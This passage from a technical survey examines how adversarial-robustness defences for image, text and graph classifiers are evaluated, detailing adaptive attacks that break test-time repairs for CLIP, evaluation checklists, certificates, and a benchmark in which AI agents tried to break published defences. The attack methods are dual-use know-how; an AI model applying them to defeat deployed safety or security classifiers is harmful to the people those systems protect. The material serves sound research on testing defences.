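| Contrastive repair (Mao and colleagues) | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| ADP | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Croce and colleagues attacked SOAP with 1,000 steps of AutoPGD, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack. They averaged the gradients at the images the repair passes through, which pushes the whole path towards an error, whereas the usual identity substitute uses only the gradient at the final repaired image. When they repeated the original single-step transfer attack, SOAP kept 54.5% accuracy, so their copy of the defence worked about as well as its inventors had reported.

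They first tested the contrastive repair with a better transfer attack, one that always passes on its strongest perturbation, even if that perturbation didn't fool the bare classifier. Accuracy under this attack was 63.9% with the repair and 59.4% without it, so the repair added about 4.5 points against an attacker who doesn't know about it. When the attack included the repair and averaged 16 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 58.4%, one point below the classifier on its own.

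There are two reasons to treat that last point with care. First, the defence normally processes 512 images at once, but Croce and colleagues had the memory for only 50, which may have weakened it, although their transfer results closely matched the original ones. Second, the published code takes its contrasting images from the same batch, so the attacker had altered those too. Croce and colleagues wrote another version in which the attacker could not alter the contrasting images, and the repair gave no gain even under a transfer attack.

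Mao and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, which takes the repair into account, and reported that it did no more harm than attacks that did not. Croce and colleagues consider this insufficient because an adaptive attack should be stronger than its non-adaptive counterpart. They make the same criticism of AID-Purifier, which repairs an image until a detector no longer flags it. Its inventors tried an adaptive attack that combined the classification loss with the detector's output, but it had little effect. AutoPGD with a substitute for the repair reduced accuracy to 43.8%, lower than the 49.3% that the classifier kept without the defence.

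ADP lost half of its reported accuracy but kept a large gain over the undefended classifier. It adds random noise to an image, takes ten denoising steps, and averages its predictions over ten such runs. Its inventors had attacked it by replacing the denoising with the identity when computing gradients. This was unnecessary, because the denoising consists of ordinary passes through a network, which can be differentiated exactly. Croce and colleagues used exact gradients, averaged over 200 draws of the noise, and measured an accuracy of 33.7%. They took only ten attack steps, so the true figure may well be lower, but nothing suggests that it is close to zero. Adversarial training gave the classifier used with the contrastive repair 59.4% at the same budget, without slowing down its predictions.

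*Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (McDermott, Yang and Mao, 2023) applies the idea to text, repairing sentences with a language model trained to fill in hidden words. The defence finds the words that the model predicts least well and replaces up to three of them with likelier words of similar meaning. It restored the correct label for 66% to 79% of the sentences that attacks had caused a classifier to mislabel. The attacks targeted only the classifier and could stop as soon as its answer changed. The repair worked mainly on errors close to the decision boundary. On news stories altered by one of the two attacks, the classifier's average loss was 1.28 where the repair succeeded and 2.24 where it failed. An attacker could probably defeat many more repairs by continuing to change words after the first error.

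### A counterattack for CLIP

Most recent work of this kind protects CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP can classify an image without a trained head by comparing the image's embedding with the embeddings of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. Adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP more robust but considerably less accurate on clean images, so a defence that leaves the weights unchanged is attractive.

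Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, start from an observation about noise. They add weak random noise $n$ to an image and measure how far its embedding moves, relative to the embedding's length:

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

Images that PGD had altered moved less than clean ones. Xing and colleagues call them "falsely stable" and suggest that the attack has trapped them in a bad region of the embedding space. Their defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), tries to push them out:

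1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, assume that the image is clean and classify it with just the noise added.
3. Otherwise, take a few PGD steps that move the embedding as far as possible from where it started.
4. Average the perturbations from all steps, with more weight on later ones, and classify the result.

Step 3 is the label-free embedding attack described earlier, run by the defender. It only moves the image's embedding away from its current value, whereas SOAP's repair uses a measure of what a good image looks like.

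Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets with 10-step PGD. With an attack budget of 1/255, TTC raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 59.8%. The best adversarially fine-tuned model scored 28.8% under attack and 42.3% on clean images. With a budget of 4/255, TTC took five steps instead of two and raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 20.6%. The extra steps reduced clean accuracy more, especially on ImageNet, where it fell from 59.7% to 34.0%.

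The attacker in these tests had CLIP's weights but didn't know about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this and describe an adaptive attack in their appendix. It replaces the counterattack with a single gradient step so that the attacker can maximise the classification loss of the counterattacked image. They say this attack might break TTC, but they report no results for it.

### Perturbations that give away the answer

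Su and Balogh (2025) ran an independent test of TTC in *ATAC*, though they were also proposing a rival defence. ATAC corrects the embedding instead of the pixels. It flips the image and rotates it by four angles, then measures how each change shifts the embedding. For attacked images, the shifts tend to point the same way. If their directions are close enough, ATAC corrects the embedding by seven times the average shift.

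ATAC's accuracy over 13 datasets was 80.9% under 10-step PGD at 4/255, but only 60.2% on clean images. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the attack must have been making images easier to classify. Su and Balogh found that this happens because PGD computed on bare CLIP pushes an image directly away from its true class. The direction of the perturbation therefore reveals that class, and ATAC can reverse the perturbation.

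ATAC averaged 81.4% accuracy on six datasets, but this figure depended on the attack. A much larger budget of 127.5/255 raised accuracy to 88.7%, while stopping PGD at the first error lowered it to 54.1% and targeting a chosen wrong class lowered it to 35.4%. None of these attacks used any knowledge of ATAC, so a different static attack was enough to remove more than half of its apparent robustness.

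They then designed two adaptive attacks for each defence. Against ATAC, one attack triggers the correction and looks for images that the correction leaves wrong, while the other tries to avoid triggering it. The attacks on TTC follow a similar plan. One limits how far the counterattack can move the embedding, and the other maximises that distance along with the classification loss. (Su and Balogh attribute the first of these to Xing and colleagues, but it differs from the attack in the TTC appendix.)

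The table shows the strongest adaptive result for both defences and two newer ones. Undefended CLIP scores below 1% in all these tests.

| Defence | Images and budget | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Six datasets, 4/255 | 16.5% | 1.3% | Designers of ATAC |
| ATAC | Six datasets, 4/255 | 76.7% | 7.2% | Its own designers |
| MAC | Ten datasets, 4/255 | 45.2% | 17.5% | Its own designers |
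| BaP | ImageNet, 1/255 | 39.6% | 27.2% | Its own designers |

TTC loses almost all of its gain. The adaptive scores for TTC and ATAC on each dataset are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests that Su and Balogh used about 240 images per dataset. The drop is too large to be explained by the sample size.

Su and Balogh call ATAC's 7.2% nontrivial. An adversarially fine-tuned CLIP averaged 7.6% on the same six datasets under ordinary PGD, which attacks that model directly because it has no repair step to ignore. ATAC's clean accuracy on those datasets was 57%, against 34% for the fine-tuned model. The repair may therefore offer a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than fine-tuning, but not the 69-point lead measured under the static attack.

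### The defences of 2026

Several later papers look for a better sign that an image has been attacked. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that the effect behind TTC reverses under strong noise, when attacked images move more than clean ones, and uses this to decide when to apply an existing defence. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) uses the common direction in which attacked embeddings shift, much as ATAC does. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that earlier defences weaken sharply as the attack budget grows, and adjusts the strength of the correction for each image. These signals help against attacks that weren't designed to hide them, but an attacker who knows the defence can account for its signal when searching for a perturbation, as Kumar and Mishra did with their detector for graph models.

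MAC, the defence in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), runs a TTC-style counterattack on both the original image and a slightly rotated, shifted or recoloured copy. It applies a stronger counterattack to versions whose embeddings are more sensitive to such changes, then averages the predictions. Under 100 steps of PGD computed on bare CLIP, MAC kept 45.2% accuracy and TTC kept 6.8%. Xing and colleagues had reported 20.6% for TTC, and the longer attack is probably only part of the reason for the drop. The test may have used TTC's two-step version instead of the five-step version intended for this attack budget, because TTC's clean accuracy on one set of pet photographs was 81.9%, close to the two-step version's 83.4% and far above the five-step version's 64.7%.

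MAC's designers also ran an adaptive attack that used BPDA, with the identity as the substitute for the whole defence. It cut MAC's accuracy to 17.5%, which is still a substantial gain over undefended CLIP, but a stronger attack would probably reduce that gain. Nearly all of MAC's robustness comes from its small random rotations and shifts, since without them it kept only 6.0% accuracy even under the static attack. The identity substitute ignores these changes, so with a shift of up to 4% of the image's width, the attack may assign its gradients to the wrong pixels. Rotations and shifts are differentiable, so an attacker could compute their gradients exactly and use the substitute only for the counterattack. The attack also seems to draw the random changes once per step, whereas Croce and colleagues averaged over 16 draws for the contrastive repair and 200 for ADP.

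*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BaP, the most recent of these defences. A backdoor is normally a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, but here the defender plants it. Wang and colleagues measure the average shift that PGD causes in one layer of CLIP, then edit that layer so that the shift produces a strong response in a chosen direction. A strong response marks an image as suspicious. BaP then takes two steps that move the embedding away from its current position, as in TTC, and one step towards the region where clean images lie.

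On 16 datasets, BaP raised accuracy under 10-step PGD at 1/255 from 1.0% to 52.3% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points. Without the two steps borrowed from TTC, accuracy under attack was 22.3%, so most of the gain depends on them. On aircraft photographs, accuracy was higher under attack (22.4%) than on clean images (20.7%), so here too the perturbations may have helped the defence. Even standard attacks could do much more harm. At 4/255, accuracy on datasets that require fine distinctions, such as between pet breeds or car models, was 43.1% under PGD and 17.4% under AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD.

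For their adaptive test, Wang and colleagues maximised

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f'(x'),y\big)-\beta\,\max\big(p(x')-\tau_0,\,0\big),$$

where $f'$ is the edited model, $p$ is the response to the planted trigger and $\tau_0$ is the level at which BaP starts a repair. The second term penalises images that would set off the detector. With $\beta=0.1$, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2%. With $\beta=1$ it was 34.7%, probably because the penalty took up too much of the search.

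This is a reasonable attack on the detector, because BaP classifies an image without repairing it if the response stays low. But the formula evaluates the model on $x'$, the image before repair, so the attack doesn't search for images that BaP detects, repairs and still gets wrong, as Croce and colleagues did. The repair has only three steps, so an attack through all of them would take little compute compared with the one on SOAP. Wang and colleagues also tried only three positive values of $\beta$ and used only ten attack steps, as in their main test. The 27.2% is therefore a loose upper bound, and no independent adaptive test of BaP appears to have been published.

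## How to judge whether an adaptive attack was strong enough

The adaptive attack on BaP left 27.2% accuracy, which could mean that the model is fairly robust or that the attack searched poorly. The same doubt applies to DGI and the GPR-GAE purifier, which both kept most of their lead. Running more attacks can't remove the doubt entirely, but some results show that an attack was weak.

### Results that should raise suspicion

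Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019 for people who test defences. They included each item because it would have exposed a failed evaluation they knew of. Many items compare two attacks. If one attacker can do everything another can, the first should do at least as much damage. If it does less, its search was inadequate.

One such comparison is of accuracy at different attack budgets. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows and reach zero when there is no limit, since the attacker could then replace the image with one from another class. If an attacker may move every pixel by half of its range, they can turn any image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. ATAC, one of the repairs for CLIP, scored 88.7% at exactly that budget (127.5/255), so the attack used to test it must have missed errors.

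This check needs care on graphs because an attacker who changes only edges can't alter a node's own features, so a model may keep some accuracy however many edges change. GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon was an extreme case. If accuracy stays flat as the attacker changes more edges, that is a reason to check whether the model still uses the edges.

The attack also needs enough steps. If doubling the number of steps finds many more errors, the original search was too short. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though one defence needed a million. They see little excuse for stopping early, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The adaptive test of BaP used ten steps. But a search that follows a useless gradient also stops improving, so finding no more errors with extra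 steps is only weak evidence that the attack was strong enough. Extra PGD steps barely changed RoCL's score, for example, but AutoAttack still found many more errors.

White-box attacks should also do more harm than black-box attacks, transferred perturbations and random noise. PGD failed this check on GIN, where random edge flips did more harm. The adaptive version of PR-BCD that Ngo and colleagues ran against RGCN also failed, because the transferred version did more harm.

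Carlini and colleagues advise making these comparisons for each input as well as on average. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on a handful of images where gradient-based attacks fail, the model's gradients may be masked, even when the averages are in the expected order. For random noise, they suggest trying a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. Gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against randomised models.

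Restarting an attack from several random points makes it less likely to miss an error by bad luck. If each start has a 30% chance of finding an existing error, ten independent starts, the number the checklist suggests, would all miss it only about 3% of the time ($0.7^{10}\approx0.03$). But the starts may not be independent, because a badly chosen loss can make all ten fail for the same reason. Testers should therefore also vary the loss, and run both attacks that aim at a particular wrong class and attacks that only move away from the right one.

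Combining the results input by input matters more as the number of attacks grows. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature* that, with enough attacks, reporting only the best one can understate the true error rate by almost 100 percentage points.

The overlap between attacks also helps show whether they were strong enough. Suppose two attacks each reduce accuracy to 50%. If the model still classifies 48% of inputs correctly under both attacks, they succeed on mostly the same inputs. If that figure is 30%, each attack fails on many inputs where the other succeeds, and a third attack would probably reduce accuracy further.

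The attack code itself needs testing. A tester can remove the defence, or fix its random choices to one value, and run the same code again. If the attack still fails, the code is probably broken. A new attack should also succeed on models that other people have already broken.

Passing every check on the list rules out only mistakes that somebody has made before. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the list as proof that a defence is robust. They expect some worthless defences to pass every check, and they note that adversarial training, among the strongest defences known at the time, did not pass them all.

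### Unequal effort

Suppose two models have true robust accuracies of 30% and 20%. A tester spends a week on an attack against the first model and lowers its accuracy to 32%, then spends an hour on the second and lowers its accuracy to 45%. The less robust model looks better by 13 points because the tester put less work into attacking it, but readers can't tell that from the two scores alone.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compared two attacks on an adversarially trained handwritten-digit classifier. The median perturbation that fooled it was 3.24 in Euclidean distance with the Carlini–Wagner attack, but 1.15 with the paper's own attack. Another network that was no more robust could have appeared nearly three times as robust if it had been tested only with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

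Testers can compare models more fairly by running every available attack on every model, keeping each model's worst result on each input, and reporting how much work went into each attack. Spending equal hours attacking each model would be unfair because some defences, such as SVD-GCN, take much longer to attack than others. Designers can help by releasing their code and trained weights. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the defences of 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

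Later papers should also use the corrected scores. If a defence was reported to have 99% accuracy and a new attack cut that to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say that later papers should compare with the 80% figure. Papers whose transfer tests still list SVD-GCN as a competitive defence do not follow this advice.

### A benchmark with common rules

The 2026 graph benchmark by Ngo and colleagues addresses the comparison problem differently, by treating every model the same way. They split each graph at random five times, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. For every split, they chose each model's settings by its accuracy on clean validation nodes, then trained it three times. They tuned the attacks' stand-in models the same way. This tuning accounted for more than three quarters of their training runs.

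Compared with fixed settings, tuning changed an attack's success rate by 5 points on average and by as much as 19. Choosing settings by clean accuracy is less generous to defences than tuning for robustness, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did, but it is closer to what an ordinary user would do. The benchmark tuned the defences under the same rules but with unequal effort, trying 4,374 combinations of settings for GRAND and 48 for GNNGuard.

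The choice of target nodes also matters. Many earlier papers attacked 40 nodes per graph, of which 10 were easy for the model, 10 were hard and 20 were random. Such a sample contains few well-connected nodes, which are much harder to attack. On Cora, the three strongest attacks made undefended models misclassify 88% of nodes with one neighbour but only 18% of nodes with fifteen. Ngo and colleagues therefore used 50 targets, including the 10 best-connected and the 10 least-connected nodes that the model classified correctly.

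Their crude baseline attack, L1D-RND, uses no gradients or stand-in model. It adds or removes an edge with equal probability. To add one, it links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample. To remove one, it cuts the link to the neighbour whose surroundings have the largest total feature values. It attacked 50 nodes in Cora in 0.17 seconds, compared with 159 seconds for PR-BCD.

L1D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended networks on the three citation graphs, but it was the strongest against some defences. The table shows the percentage of target nodes misclassified on Cora when the attacker changed edges after training. GCORN, which constrains the network's weights, and RUNG, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, are newer defences. "Best other" is the highest score among the six more elaborate attacks, all computed on stand-ins.

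| Model | L1D-RND, one edge | Best other, one edge | L1D-RND, two edges | Best other, two edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (undefended) | 13.2 | 32.1 | 22.5 | 53.9 |
| RGCN | 15.6 | 32.4 | 29.6 | 58.0 |
| RUNG | 22.8 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| GCORN | 28.5 | 22.5 | 32.7 | 31.6 |
| GRAND | 34.1 | 14.4 | 63.5 | 30.0 |

The differences for RUNG and GCORN are small compared with the variation between runs, but those for GRAND are not. With a budget of two edges, the crude attack fooled GRAND more than twice as often as the best elaborate attack. Across all budgets on the three citation graphs, L1D-RND was the strongest attack on GRAND in 26 of 30 tests.

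The benchmark ranks GRAND as the second-best defence on citation graphs, but it averages over all seven attacks, and an attacker would pick the best one. Judged by the strongest attack with two edges, GRAND does worse than the undefended GCN on Cora (63.5% against 53.9%) and Citeseer (60.7% against 54.7%), and better only on PubMed. Mujkanovic and colleagues had already found that GRAND's lead on Cora ML almost vanished under an adaptive attack, though they used one budget for the whole graph.

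Ngo and colleagues suggest that L1D-RND works because it attaches targets to hubs and because its changes differ from those that defences are designed to handle. They recommend it as a baseline, which makes sense because it takes little computation. If an elaborate attack does less harm than a method that needs only random choices and a list of hubs, its score is weak evidence of the model's robustness.

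### Certificates

A model's accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A *certificate* is a proof that no allowed change to a given input can alter the model's answer, so the share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified is a lower bound. Without any certificates, the lower bound is zero.

*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* introduced robustness certificates for contrastive graph encoders. Its method, Randomized Edgedrop Smoothing, removes edges at random and certifies the encoder on unlabelled data. The paper also proved that the guarantee holds for classifiers trained on the encoder's output.

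A simplified version for a plain classifier shows why dropping edges can give a guarantee. The defender makes many copies of the graph, drops each edge with probability $\beta$ in every copy, and lets the copies vote on a node's class. Let $p$ be the share of votes that the correct class gets on the clean graph. Now an attacker adds $\Delta$ edges. A copy loses all of them with probability $\beta^\Delta$, and such a copy is indistinguishable from a copy of the clean graph. The correct class therefore keeps at least

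$$\beta^{\Delta}\,p$$

of the votes, and if this exceeds one half, no other class can win. With $\beta=0.9$ and $p=0.95$, the guaranteed share is 0.505 after six added edges and 0.454 after seven, so the certificate covers six. In practice the defender has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee comes with a small chance of error.

The drawback is that each copy is missing 90% of the edges. A node with four neighbours keeps none of them in about two thirds of the copies, since $0.9^4\approx0.66$. With $\beta=0.5$, each copy keeps more of the graph, but the guaranteed share after one added edge is only 0.475, so the certificate covers nothing. A model can therefore get a strong certificate by making little use of the graph.

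Certificates and attacks together give an interval. Take two models with 100 test nodes each, attacked and certified at the same budget:

| | Certified correct | Still correct under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 | 70 | between 48% and 70% |
| Model B | 40 | 62 | between 40% and 62% |
| Model B, after a better attack | 40 | 45 | between 40% and 45% |

For 22 of A's nodes, nobody knows whether an allowed change could cause an error. At first the intervals overlap, so either model could be more robust. Once the better attack brings B down to 45%, the intervals no longer overlap and A is certainly more robust. Only this kind of comparison holds even when the two models were attacked with unequal effort.

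Wide intervals are common because a proof can be loose. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best uncertified defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could prove. They also point out that a certificate normally covers only the specific test inputs it was computed for. Ngo and colleagues left certificates out of their benchmark because most of the defences lacked compatible code for computing them.

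### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no program could design adaptive attacks. Such a program could have given every defence the same thorough test. Their evidence was the variety of the thirteen defences they broke. They sorted their methods into six themes, and even the most common, attacking the complete defence as one function, was used in only seven of the thirteen attacks.

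They also found that every tool they needed already existed and that the earlier tests had failed because of poor methodology. A language model might therefore be able to automate adaptive attacks by reading a defence's code and deciding which tool fits, which a fixed suite like AutoAttack can't do.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *AutoAdvExBench*. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the 2020 paper. They narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 that covered a varied set of image defences and had public code. They could run the code for only 46 of these papers, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defences that Google had rewritten as clear, simple exercises for a course.

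An AI agent received a defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget. It succeeded if its altered images reduced the model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

| Model running the agent | Course exercises broken, of 24 | Published implementations broken, of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 |

Much of the difficulty had little to do with robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 implementations running in usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and made a single-step attack work on 13 and a full attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came before it had attacked anything. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked.

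The later failures fit the 2020 argument better. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could take steps but never worked out how to correct their direction. Tramèr and colleagues thought an adaptive attack needed a person to choose that correction.

These scores are from March 2025. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, probably most of all at handling obstacles like old libraries, so the scores are a poor guide to what an agent could do in late 2026. The maximum possible score is also unknown, because some defences may really keep more than half of their clean accuracy under attack, and no agent could break those under the benchmark's rule.

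A successful attack counts in full whether a person or an automated agent found it, because anyone can check an adversarial image by running the model on it. When an agent fails, a stronger attack might still succeed, so the same checks apply as when a person fails. Agents are attractive because they are cheap, costing from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. At those prices, a tester could at least give two rival models the same number of attempts.

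### Whether white-box attackers are realistic

Ngo and colleagues reasonably call white-box access a strong and often unrealistic assumption. For example, a company that looks for fraud in a payment network keeps its model on its own servers, and a fraudster sees only a small part of the graph. A white-box attack would test that model against an attacker it is unlikely to face.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some information secret, provided that it is easy to replace after a leak and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a model's weights meet them poorly, because replacing them means retraining the model and each answer the model gives reveals a little about them. If the model starts from a public encoder, the attacker already has most of the network.

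A white-box test can also be useful when there is no attacker. Someone who wants to know how a car's vision system behaves in the worst cases can't wait for them to occur by chance, but can search for them with full access to the model. Because the purpose is to measure the system, it doesn't matter whether a real attacker would have that access. Researchers who use robustness to compare machine perception with human perception can use white-box tests in a similar way.

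Not every robustness claim needs a white-box test. Carlini and colleagues say that a spam filter meant to resist outsiders needs a very different evaluation from a car's vision system, and that critics should test a defence within its stated limits. Finding that a rotated image fools a model is useful, but it doesn't refute a claim that the model is robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255.

They do reject one kind of limited attacker, one who doesn't know that a defence exists. Carlini and Wagner included this attacker in their 2017 study of detectors only to show that some detectors failed even then. They later regretted not saying so clearly, and asked others to stop citing the study to justify such tests. It is reasonable to test against an attacker who lacks the model's weights, but there is no good reason to assume that this attacker has never heard of the defence.

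### What static attacks can measure

A static attack is a fair test when the claim is about a limited attacker. The denoiser that won the NIPS competition resisted attackers who had no access to it, and a model's accuracy in fog or under random edge changes matters to people who expect fog or faulty data. But if the real attacker could query the model, the test should allow queries too.

Static attacks are also a low-effort way to start. Any error they find is as real as one found by an adaptive attack, so if a defence fails against L1D-RND, or against the perturbed graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published, that failure is enough to refute a claim of worst-case robustness at the perturbation budget tested.

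A failed static attack can't establish worst-case robustness or show which of two models is more robust. It also doesn't reliably show that other attackers with the same limited knowledge would fail. On GRAND, L1D-RND did far more damage than the elaborate attacks, even though it used less information and they used a trained surrogate model.
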